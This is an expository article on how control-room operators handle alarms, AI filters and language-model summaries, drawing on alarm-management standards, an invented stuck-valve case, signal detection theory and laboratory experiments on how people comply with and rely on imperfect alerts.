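# How operators of safety-critical machinery handle alerts and summaries produced by AI

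## What alarms are for, and what learned systems do to them

An alarm signals that something is abnormal and that an operator must act in time to prevent harm. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors, power grids, ships and aircraft all rely on alarms because a small crew cannot read thousands of measurements one by one. A computer compares each sensor reading with a fixed limit (the setpoint), and when a reading passes its limit, a horn sounds and a light flashes. In older control rooms, every alarm has its own lit tile on a panel. Newer rooms show alarms as lines in a list or as symbols on a diagram of the plant.

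Engineers have begun to put learned systems between the alarm limit and the operator. These are programs whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of written out as rules. They may hide, rank, predict or summarise alarms. ABS's *Alarm Management*, a 2025 booklet from the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical rules for ships, recommends learned systems for filtering and ranking alarms, for prediction, and for adjusting limits to changing conditions. It says they ease the load on crews but gives no measurements to support this. The operator then receives a mixture of alarms, forecasts and advice, and the word "alert" covers all of them.

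### What counts as an alarm

Two standards govern alarms in process plants, the American ANSI/ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Many plants also use EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, now in its fourth edition (2024).

The two standards share a definition of an alarm, which *Alarm Management*, a page by the safety consultancy exida, explains phrase by phrase. An alarm must be audible or visible, so a limit that only triggers a control action or a log entry is not an alarm. It must be directed to the operator, so a message for a maintenance technician does not count. It must indicate a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition, and the operator must have a defined response to make promptly. IChemE (2021), the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives "pump stopped" and "valve closed" as normal events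 that plants should not present as alarms. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, operators also need enough time to carry out the defined response before the plant's condition escalates.

Much of what learned systems produce does not meet this definition. A forecast that a tank will overflow in twenty minutes describes something that has not happened yet, and a high score for "unusual behaviour" comes with no defined response. EEMUA lists notices that fall short of an alarm separately, as alerts, events and prompts.

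EEMUA's guide bases an alarm's priority on how severe the consequence would be and how long the operator has before it occurs. One of the guide's methods plots the two on a grid, where a possible injury two minutes away would rank high and a batch of off-grade product an hour away would rank low. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents that operate a chemical process, follows the same logic for its 22 alarms. Alarms for a tripped pump have priority 1, those for process conditions 1 or 2, and those for product quality 3. The alarm limits are also set short of the protective limits, so someone can still act before the automatic protection does.

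In alarm rationalisation, a team of plant staff reviews each alarm, decides whether it should exist, sets its limit and priority, and records the reasons. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) says that a full review takes a great deal of staff time, and it allows existing plants to begin with their "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly.

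### What the operator does

An operator who handles an alarm well notices it, diagnoses the cause, chooses a response, acts, and then checks that the plant is recovering. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) divides a reactor crew's work in nearly the same way, into monitoring, detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. The task analysis in *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pattern also holds for shift operators at Fermilab, a U.S. particle accelerator laboratory. These operators learn the current state of the machine, watch the beam for violations, find the equipment responsible, diagnose the change it needs and then make that change, calling in a specialist when a repair is beyond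 them.

Pressing the "acknowledge" button silences the horn and turns a flashing light steady, but it shows only that an operator has noticed the alarm. *OperAItor* states that acknowledging one of its simulated alarms neither changes the state of the process nor clears a protective interlock, the automatic device that blocks or stops equipment. Operators can therefore acknowledge every alarm in a control room while nobody works on the cause.

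Most of the skill in handling alarms is in diagnosis. One fault usually sets off several alarms, and the operator has to work back from them to the original fault. This takes situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, point out that automation makes this harder. Operators of highly automated plants spend long stretches only watching, and then an alarm suddenly makes them essential when they know least about what the plant has been doing.

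### Nuisance alarms, floods and the benchmarks

Alarm systems commonly fail operators by producing nuisance alarms, which call for no action or repeat without new information. Many occur because the alarm limit is too close to the normal reading, so ordinary fluctuations repeatedly push the measurement across it. Engineers call this a chattering alarm. In paper mills, up to half of all alarms can be meaningless to the operator, according to *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (2022). The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that operators who encounter many false alarms lose confidence in the system and want more evidence before they act.

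An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them. Floods come with real upsets because a large disturbance pushes many measurements past their limits at once, so the alarm system tends to be least useful when the crew needs it most. EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from the American power industry's research institute, puts the number of alarms in the hundreds for the first several minutes after a nuclear plant shuts down suddenly.

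The standards quantify both problems. The table gives the values that the IChemE Safety Centre drew from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and the third edition of EEMUA 191, along with the Centre's own threshold for poor performance.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes in steady running | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
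| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for a day or so) | under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | under 1% | over 5% |
| Mix of priorities | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | far from this mix |

The first figure is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to evaluate the situation, take corrective action and see the measurement start returning to normal before she is ready for the next alarm. Under the same guidance, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes.

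A daily average can hide a flood of alarms. A target of one alarm every ten minutes allows 144 a day, so a console that received 140 in one hour and none for the rest of the day would meet it. The benchmarks therefore also measure the worst ten minutes and the share of time in flood. Targets vary in strictness. A table of example metrics in an article hosted by Emerson, a maker of control systems, gives one to two alarms per ten minutes as its target, while the Safety Centre already calls two sub-optimal. Honeywell (2005) described EEMUA's rates as aggressive and said that someone still had to confirm that plants could attain them. The Safety Centre warns that its values suit large process plants with a central control room, and that other industries need to adjust them.

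ABB, another control-system maker, interprets EEMUA 191 to mean that plant managers cannot hold an operator accountable for overlooking an alarm if they have not brought alarm rates down to a reasonable level.

### Processing by written rules

Engineers used rules to reduce the number of alarms long before learned systems existed. The simplest rules work on one signal at a time. With a deadband, an alarm that sounds at 80 °C clears only when the temperature falls to, say, 78 °C, so small fluctuations around 80 °C don't keep setting it off. A delay timer lets the alarm sound only after the reading has stayed past its limit for some seconds. An operator can also shelve an alarm, which silences it for a limited time.

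Other rules use the relation between alarms, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes several. Software can suppress a low-pressure alarm during start-up, when low pressure is normal. It can drop the "high level" alarm once "high-high level" has sounded, or show "pump trip" but not the "low flow" that results from it. It can hold back minor alarms during a major event. It can also generate a new alarm if the plant shuts down and one control rod fails to reach the bottom, or if an expected alarm does not come.

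Filtering means hiding alarms, and the Commission distinguishes between removing an alarm altogether and moving it to a separate list that the operator can open on request. Opening the list takes time, and she has to remember to do it. Designers also cannot foresee every disturbance, so she may need an alarm that they judged unimportant. If the system instead ranks all the alarms and hides none, she has to pick out the urgent ones by eye and may miss one.

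Somebody wrote each of these rules for a stated reason, and an engineer who wonders why an alarm did not appear can find the rule and read it. A learned system's behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the output matched past data, and an engineer cannot read those in the same way. Learned systems fail on disturbances that are missing from their training data, and these gaps are harder to find by inspection than the disturbances a rule's author did not think of. EEMUA's 2024 guide, which has about 200 pages, covers neural networks and pattern recognition in an appendix of about six pages.

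### How the learned functions work

A conventional alarm monitors one measurement, while an anomaly detector monitors how several measurements vary together. In one common method, principal component analysis, engineers collect readings from normal operation and compute the few directions in which the readings jointly vary. These directions form the columns of a matrix *P*. For a new set of readings *x*, scaled in the same way, the software computes the part that the normal pattern can reproduce, *PPᵀx*, and uses the size of the remainder, ‖*x* − *PPᵀx*‖², as a score. A valve that is 80 per cent open while the flow through it is a fifth of normal gives a high score, even when neither reading has passed its own limit. The operator may get an early warning, but the score does not identify the cause or how to respond.

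*Grouping similar alarm sequences.* A fault spreads through a plant along pipes and control loops and tends to set off alarms in a characteristic order. Software can compare a new sequence with old ones and name the fault that produced the closest match. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris, 2021) describes one version. It starts from a list of possible faults, which a plant would take from its safety review. A simulator runs each fault at several magnitudes, with sensor noise, and records which alarms follow. A measurement counts only if it stays in alarm for a minimum time. The model treats the fault as a hidden state and the alarms as its visible output. It has probabilities for the starting state, for moving from one state to another, and for each state producing each alarm. Training adjusts these to make the recorded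 sequences as probable as possible. Given a new sequence, an algorithm finds the series of hidden states that best explains it, and the software reports the most frequent state in that series as the cause.

Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris report high accuracy, even from the first few alarms of a sequence, on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. They state that the method assumes faults occur one at a time. If two occur together, the final step still names only one.

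*Prediction before a limit.* The simplest forecast extends the current trend in a straight line. If a reactor is at 150 °C, its limit is 170 °C and the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute, the alarm will sound in (170 − 150) ÷ 2 = 10 minutes. A learned model replaces the straight line with a curve fitted to earlier upsets, and may use valve positions and flows as well as temperature. This gives the operator more time to act, but if she acts on the forecast and no alarm sounds, she cannot easily tell whether she prevented it or whether it was never going to sound. With the adaptive limits that ABS recommends, she also can no longer memorize the value at which an alarm sounds.

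*Summaries from a language model.* A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text one fragment at a time. To get a summary, engineers give it, as text, the alarm log, the names and priorities of the alarms, recent measurements and perhaps the plant's procedures, and instruct it to state what has happened and what to do. The model can bring together material that the operator would otherwise collect from several screens. Its basic mechanism does not tie each sentence to a line of the log. Unless the designers add a check or a link back to the source, a summary can omit an alarm or include a cause for which the log has no evidence, and still read just as smoothly.

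### One failed valve, 80 alarms

An invented case shows how these functions combine. At 14:02 the valve that controls cooling water to a chemical reactor sticks shut. By 14:12 the console has logged 80 alarms. Of these, 18 are status messages such as "valve closed", and 24 are repeats from three chattering alarms. Another 27 come from other parts of the plant affected by the loss of cooling. Ten concern the valve and the reactor directly. The remaining alarm, low oil pressure on the cooling-water pump, comes from an oil line that has begun to leak and is unrelated to the valve. If each alarm took ten minutes, the operator would need more than thirteen hours to handle them all.

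Filtering comes first. Good rationalisation and a few deadbands would have removed the 18 status messages and the 24 repeats without any learning, leaving 38 alarms. The learned filter then hides 28 more as consequences of the valve failure. These include the oil alarm, because in every earlier failure on record the pump had tripped against the shut valve and its oil pressure had dropped as it slowed. The operator's list of ten alarms now fits on one screen, but it no longer shows her the oil leak or the order and timing of the other hidden alarms. That timing can carry meaning; in a test that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes, one operator objected to the suppression of routine shutdown alarms because their timing helps the crew follow events. The system still meets the benchmark with ten alarms in ten minutes, because the benchmark counts only what the console announces.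 The pump never tripped this time, which is a clue to the error, but it shows up only as a missing alarm. A written rule for expected alarms that fail to arrive would catch it.

Next a language model condenses the ten alarms and the plant data into three sentences: "The cooling valve is shut although the control system is commanding it open. The reactor will reach its automatic shutdown limit in about eleven minutes. The operator should open the bypass line around the valve." The diagnosis is correct, and the operator might have needed several of those eleven minutes to reach it alone. But the summary also removes the ten alarms from her view, along with any other explanation that would fit them, such as a faulty position sensor on a valve that is really open. The summary could still mention the oil pressure, but only if the model works from the full log rather than the filtered list, and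 she may not know which one the designers chose.

The system then raises the reactor temperature alarm to the highest priority and sends it to the shift supervisor. Two people now attend to the most urgent problem, but the nine other alarms move down the list. The supervisor has seen only one alarm and three sentences, and so has less information than the operator. The original priorities were set in a review with written reasons, but nobody at the console can look up the reasons for the model's new order.

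The operator opens the bypass. The same pump feeds it, and with failing lubrication that pump now has to carry the whole cooling load.

Everything the system told her about the valve was true, but assessing the case also requires answering three questions about her. Can she still judge which alarm has priority when the system has hidden 70 of the 80 and a model has ranked the rest? Does she follow the system when she should, as with the valve, and look further when she should, as with the pump? If she doubts the system, can she override it, meaning reject or reverse what it has advised, ranked or hidden, before the eleven minutes run out?

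## What theory says about acting on an imperfect alert

An operator who responds to an alert may stop a pump that was running normally, which loses production. If she does not respond, she may leave a failing pump running, and the plant may lose the pump and whatever depends on it. Engineers can use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such choices that dates from the 1940s, to work out which choice is better on average. The theory assumes that the operator knows how often the alert system errs and weighs that knowledge correctly, and experiments have to test whether people do this.

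### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alert system reduces its evidence about an event to a score, such as a temperature or the output of a learned model, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Real problems tend to score higher than harmless events, but their scores overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. An alert is a hit if the problem is real and a false alarm if the event is harmless. Not alerting is a miss if the problem is real and correct if the event is harmless.

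Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two groups of scores lie. It is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, on the assumption that both groups follow a bell curve of the same width. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, show how to compute it from a system's record:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

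Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A system that catches 95% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless events has a sensitivity of d′ = 1.645 − (−1.645) = 3.29. Engineers can move the threshold by changing one setting, but they need better sensors, more informative data or a better model to raise the sensitivity.

### How likely an alert is to be real

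Suppose a plant logs 2,000 events a day and 10 of them need action, a base rate of 0.5%. A learned filter sorts the events and is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It shows the operator 9.5 of the 10 real problems on an average day, along with 5% of the 1,990 harmless events, which is 99.5. She therefore sees about 109 alerts. Bayes' rule gives the chance that any one of them is real:

P(real | shown) = (0.95 × 0.005) ÷ (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) = 8.7%

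When harmless events outnumber real ones 199 to 1, more than nine in ten alerts from a "95% accurate" filter are false, even though the filter wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless events.

The filter hides the other 1,891 events each day, and on average 0.5 of them is real, or about one in 3,800. If the operator spot-checks 5% of the hidden events, she opens about 95 a day and finds a miss about once in 40 days. In that time, 19 of the 20 real problems the filter hides get past her checks. If the filter began to miss twice as many real problems, she would find one about every 20 days, and it could take her months to distinguish the change from bad luck.

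A learned filter can report a misleading probability. Because real problems are rare in plant records, developers often balance the training data by duplicating rare cases or discarding common ones. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves how a probability should change when the base rate changes, provided that real and harmless events each look the same as before. The model's odds should be multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of real and harmless events gives an alert a 95% chance of being real, or odds of 19 to 1. In a plant where the base-rate odds are 1 to 199, the correct odds are 19 to 199, or a probability of 8.7%, but the screen will show 95% if the developers skip this correction.

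### When an alert deserves a response

Whether 8.7% is high enough depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that the problem is real. If the operator ignores the alert, her average loss is *p* × C_miss. If she responds, it is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Responding is better when (1 − *p*) × C_false is smaller than *p* × C_miss, which rearranges to

*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a false response counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 50, an alert is worth responding to when the chance of a real problem is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. About one in eleven of the filter's alerts is real, so they are worth responding to even though most are false. Responding to all 109 gives a daily loss of 99.5 from the false ones and 25 from the half a problem that the filter hides, compared with 500 for ignoring them all. Elkan makes the same point with a bank that refuses a large card payment even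 though the payment is probably legitimate.

Each cost in the rule is the extra cost of a wrong choice compared with the correct choice in the same situation. Suppose that stopping a machine always costs 10 in lost production, and that an ignored fault does damage worth 30. Missing the fault then costs only 20 more than stopping in time, and the threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 20), or 33%. An engineer who enters the full 30 as the cost of a miss gets a threshold of 25%, so the machine will be stopped too readily. Elkan warns that people easily make such mistakes when they think in costs, because they measure different entries from different baselines.

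The 8.7% is also an average over strong and weak alerts. With this filter, a harmless event is as likely as a real one to produce a score exactly at the threshold, so an alert that only just passes is no more likely to be real than the base rate of 0.5%. Under the 2% rule, the operator should not act on that alert. She can tell weak alerts from strong ones only if the display also shows the score or some other sign of strength.

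### Moving the threshold

With sensitivity fixed, engineers can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. The table shows the same filter, with d′ = 3.29, at three thresholds. The last two columns give the average daily loss if the operator responds to every alert and nothing else, counting each false response as a loss of 1.

| Threshold | Real problems shown | False alarms | Chance that an alert is real | Real problems hidden | Cost if a miss costs 50 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
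|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 334 | 2.9% | 0.1 | 339 | 434 |
| Middle | 9.5 | 99.5 | 8.7% | 0.5 | 125 | 600 |
| High | 8.3 | 20 | 29% | 1.7 | 104 | 1,697 |

When a miss carries a penalty of 50, the high threshold gives the lowest total penalty of the three, but when a miss carries a penalty of 1,000, the low threshold does. Designers of safety systems usually have the larger figure in mind. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) describe this as the fail-safe approach, in which designers set thresholds very low to minimize misses and most of the resulting alarms are false.

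The calculation depends on the operator responding to all 344 alerts a day that the low threshold produces. If she learns from false alarms to ignore the system, the plant ends up with both false alarms and misses.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) describes two ways people can depend on an alert system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert. Reliance is not acting or checking when the system is silent. An operator can show one without the other. She may hurry to every alert but still inspect the pumps each hour because she does not trust the system to catch every problem, or she may dismiss most alerts yet take every quiet hour as proof that all is well.

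An ideal operator's compliance depends on the chance that an alert is real, and her reliance depends on the chance that silence is correct. Moving the threshold changes both. At the low threshold in the table, 2.9% of alerts are real, and an event is present in about one of every 17,000 cases without an alert. At the high threshold, 29% of alerts are real, and an event is present in about one of every 1,200 cases without an alert. The operator therefore has less reason to comply with alerts and more reason to rely on silence at the low threshold than at the high one.

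The theory also gives a standard for overriding the filter. Suppose the operator has evidence of her own, such as a flow reading that the filter does not use. With costs of 1 and 50 and no filter, she should respond when that evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a real problem as from a harmless event. After an alert from the middle-threshold filter, she should respond unless her evidence is at least nearly five times as likely to come from a harmless event as from a real problem. If the filter has hidden the event, she should respond only when her evidence is at least about 76 times as likely to come from a real problem as from a harmless event. A good filter deserves a great deal of weight, but strong enough evidence can outweigh it in either direction. She can weigh evidence about a hidden event only if she has some way of finding out that the event occurred.

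Researchers can compare people with this ideal by measuring how far each person's cutoff shifts. Wiczorek and Meyer measure both shifts from the cutoff a person uses when working unaided. Compliance is how much the person lowers it when an alert appears, and reliance is how much the person raises it when the system is silent. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which person and aid are equally sensitive, each with d′ = 1, and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The ideal cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 after silence. By Wiczorek and Meyer's measure, compliance should be 0.63 and reliance 1.01. Reliance should be larger because the aid leans towards alerting, which makes its silence better evidence than its alerts.

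Researchers dispute whether compliance and reliance come from two kinds of trust. Meyer raised the possibility in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). A later experiment, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, concludes that they do not, because its overall analysis favoured the view that trust did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. Whatever their psychological cause, the two behaviours are distinct, and a study that measures only one can overlook part of an alert system's effect on its users.

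### What a person and an aid achieve together

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best that a person and an alert system can do together, and found that the gain from combining them is often small. A plant that keeps an operator in the loop because two judges are better than one might therefore gain little. If the person and the aid each have a sensitivity of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. A person with 1 and an aid with 0.5 can reach 1.08, and a person with 1 and an aid with 2 can reach 2.06, so in both cases the less sensitive of the two adds almost nothing. Part of the loss arises because the alert gives only a yes or no. Two judges with a sensitivity of 1 each could reach 1.41 if they shared their full scores.

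Those figures assume that the person gives the aid exactly the weight it deserves. If she gives it too much, the pair's performance falls towards that of the aid alone, and if she gives it too little, it falls towards her own. Trusting a weak aid too much makes the pair perform worse than the person would alone, while trusting an aid three times as sensitive as the person too little makes the pair perform worse than the aid would alone. Mistakes in trust reduce performance least when the person and the aid are about equally good.

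Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure the person's share in the outcome. They take the uncertainty about her action that remains once the system's output is known, and divide it by the total uncertainty about her action. An operator who always does what the system indicates scores zero. If the system alerts in half of all cases, and the operator also acts in half of all cases but departs from the system in one case in ten, whether or not it has alerted, she scores about 47%. The measure counts her departures even when they are mistakes, so a high score shows independence but not necessarily competence. Douer and Meyer also consider the case in which the person gets all her information about an event through the system. She can still press a button to reject the advice, but she has no basis for doing so.

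### Which part of the work the system takes over

Signal detection theory treats every aid as a source of yes-or-no answers, but learned systems in control rooms do several different jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a low or high degree. The table assigns alert functions to these stages and lists errors that could arise in the earlier example, where the cooling-water valve stuck shut while an oil leak began on the pump.

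| Stage | Functions | A possible error in the valve case |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Filtering and ranking | The oil-pressure alarm never reaches the operator |
| Analysing | Anomaly scores, forecasts, the diagnosis in a summary | The summary blames the valve when its position sensor is faulty |
| Deciding | Recommended actions, escalation to a supervisor | The advice is to open a bypass that the failing pump must feed |
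| Acting | Automatic shutdown, or software that opens the bypass itself | The bypass opens before anyone has checked the pump |

Some functions cover more than one stage. A filter that hides an alarm as a mere consequence of the valve failure automates part of the analysis (what caused the alarm) and part of the decision (whether anyone needs to respond), even though it seems only to tidy the list. A language model's summary usually combines an analysis ("the cooling valve is shut") with a decision ("open the bypass"), and the text doesn't show where one ends and the other begins.

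The stage that is automated also affects how an operator can override the system. She can override a recommendation by doing something else, and she can check a diagnosis if the readings behind it are still on the screen. She can override a filter only if she suspects that it has hidden something. An error in gathering information passes into every later stage.

The four stages are more useful for describing what a designer has automated than for predicting how operators will behave with it. In a reply to Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning largely accept his criticism that such models may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems. They agree that the results of working with automation probably depend on more than how people process information.

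### Trust matched to capability

An operator cannot apply Bayes' rule to a hundred alerts a day, and she seldom knows the filter's error rates. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust takes the place of such calculations when a system is too complex to understand fully. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, here the automation, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences how much an operator uses the system, but she may trust an aid and still not use it because she has no time or because consulting it takes more effort than it saves.

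On this account, designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust leads to misuse, and they cite pilots who left an Airbus A320's autopilot in control until it crashed the aircraft. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In their calculations, Meyer and Kuchar use a numerical version of the same idea, the proportion in which an ideal operator shifts her cutoff.

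Trust can be about right on average and still be a poor guide. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust varies with capability. If an operator trusts a filter that is right 95% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 70% of the time, her trust has poor resolution. They use "specificity" for whether trust applies to particular parts of a system rather than to the whole. A filter might be excellent on pump trips, which fill its training data, and poor on electrical faults, which appear there only three times. An operator with a single overall level of trust will trust it too little on pump trips and too much on electrical faults. Retraining can also change the filter's capability overnight, while her trust is still based on last month's version.

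The daily filter example shows why calibration is harder for silence than for alerts. The operator sees about 100 false alarms a day and soon learns how often an alert is false. She learns that the filter has hidden a real problem only through her spot-checks, about once in 40 days, unless the problem later causes visible trouble. She therefore has plenty of experience to guide her compliance but very little to guide her reliance. Plants could give her more information about misses by having engineers review a large sample of hidden events and report the result to the control room.

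### What the theory leaves out

Meyer and Kuchar list the simplifying assumptions behind their calculations. Several of these assumptions do not hold in a control room, which changes the results.

These calculations assume that events occur independently over time, but alarms come in floods. The 0.5% base rate is an average over the whole day. If the share of events needing action rises to 20% during an upset, an alert from the same filter has an 83% chance of being real. Above a share of about 28%, even an event the filter hides has more than a 2% chance of needing action, which is enough to justify a response. A filter that is safe to rely on during a quiet night can therefore be unsafe during the upsets it was bought for, even if its accuracy has not changed.

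The rule for acting leaves out how long a response takes. If each of the 109 alerts takes ten minutes, they fill 18 hours of the day, even though the rate is below the industry benchmark of one every ten minutes. During a flood of alerts, responding to a false one also delays the response to a real one. If that delay makes a false response ten times as harmful, the threshold for acting rises from 2% to 17%, and an alert with an 8.7% chance of being real no longer justifies a response. The operator then needs to rank alerts by expected harm avoided per minute of her time, which requires knowing how long each response will take. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier findings that people rely more on automation under time pressure, and that this does not necessarily improve their decisions.

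The calculations also assume that, for any given state of the plant, the operator's information is independent of the aid's. Suppose the aid misses 5% of real problems and the operator misses 10%. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.5% of problems. If they rely on the same faulty transmitter, they could both miss as many as 5%, ten times as many. Similarly, if the operator checks a summary against the screen the model drew it from, she learns little about whether the screen is right. She can check that better with a separate gauge or by calling someone beside the pump.

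Operators and plants do not always face the same costs, although the theory assumes they do. A plant may lose 50 times as much from a miss as from a false response, but a manager who reprimands operators for needless shutdowns can reduce that ratio to five for an operator. Her threshold for acting then rises to 17%, and it becomes sensible for her to ignore the filter's alerts even though this is bad for the plant. The theory also treats her sensitivity as fixed, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they no longer have reason to practise because of automation.

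The hardest assumption to repair in signal detection theory is that every answer is yes or no. A summary can be partly right. In the valve case, the diagnosis was correct but the recommended action was dangerous, because the text left out the oil pressure. Scoring that summary as simply a hit or a miss would ignore either the omission or the correct diagnosis. An engineer can instead judge separately whether the summary includes each alarm that matters and whether the log supports each claim. Hits, misses and false alarms then apply to each judgement, and if three claims are each right 95% of the time and err independently, all three are right 86% of the time. But an operator reads the summary as one account, and a correct first sentence may make her more willing to accept the third, an effect that the theory does not include.

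## Laboratory experiments on following and ignoring alerts

Signal detection theory gives the ideal response to an alert system whose error rates are known. Psychologists measure how far people depart from it by having volunteers, mostly students, use simulated alert systems with scripted errors. Scripting the errors lets them count how often someone ignores a correct alert or follows a false one. Most of these experiments add a second task, such as steering, because a person with nothing else to do can check everything.

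### Ignoring alerts

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were true, a habit researchers call probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or to none.

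Matching is a poor policy for an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and she responds to 25 at random, she catches about six of the true ones and misses 19. With a penalty of 1 point for a false response and 50 for a miss, she loses about 956 points, compared with 75 if she responds to every alarm. If the two penalties were equal, she would do better to ignore all 100. Whatever the penalties, matching at random can't beat the better of these two policies, because its expected loss is a weighted average of theirs. Matching makes more sense if she can pick out the true alarms by checking the equipment, or if she responds to a few to find out whether the system has improved.

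People also underuse good aids when they have only one task to do. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to sort simulated products into faulty and intact by the length of bars on a screen. Half of the products were faulty. Working alone, the students had an average sensitivity of 1.79, equivalent to being right about 81% of the time. Half of the students then got an aid whose cues were right 90% of the time (a sensitivity of 2.6), and the other half got one that was right 70% of the time (1.05).

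Among students who received no feedback on their decisions, those with the better aid reached a sensitivity of 2.0. That was not significantly better than working alone, and they could have reached 2.6 by always following the aid. Those with the weaker aid scored 1.6, worse than working alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people underuse good aids and overuse poor ones.

The students' cutoffs support only the first half of that conclusion. Given the students' own sensitivity, the ideal shift in cutoff under the theory was about 1.2 in each direction for the better aid and about 0.5 for the weaker one. Without feedback, students with the better aid shifted too little, by 0.8 after an alert and 0.6 after silence. Students with the weaker aid shifted by 0.5 and 0.2, so on average they did not give it too much weight. Yet their sensitivity fell, whereas ideal use of the aid would have raised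 it to about 2.0. They may have followed the aid inconsistently from picture to picture, or looked less carefully once they had an aid. In either case, it is unclear whether persuading them to trust it less would have helped.

### False alarms against misses

An engineer who sets an alert threshold needs to know whether false alarms or missed problems do more damage to the operator's work. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and students had to add the position of a bar to that of a needle and compare the sum with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds.

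Each student did 80 trials, and the gauge left its safe range in 40 of them. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The last two aids were each right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

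| Aid | Sensitivity in detecting failures | Average response time | Response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms were much worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of its true alerts but took about four times as long to do so as students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts at once and caught nearly all the failures that it missed. Their sensitivity and speed did not differ significantly from those of students without an aid.

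Both imperfect aids also made the steering worse, but this result is harder to interpret. The false-alarm-prone aid was always right when it was silent, so students could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded, but they steered badly even during the silence. Dixon and colleagues infer that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, possibly because false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as faulty. But this aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who glanced at the gauge early in a trial may have been preparing for a likely alert. Dixon and colleagues object that such preparation should have made responses faster, whereas responses were slower.

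Later work has not settled how much false alarms affect reliance or how much misses affect compliance, though in some experiments misses reduced compliance slightly. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) removed one possible cause of these effects by making both kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to false alarms or to misses, but participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms. A survey of operators' trust in an alert system could therefore give the same score for a crew that ignores alerts and a crew that keeps checking for problems when there is no alert.

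These results weaken the case for the fail-safe approach, which assumes that a false alarm wastes only the time spent responding to it. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, false alarms also slowed responses to true alerts.

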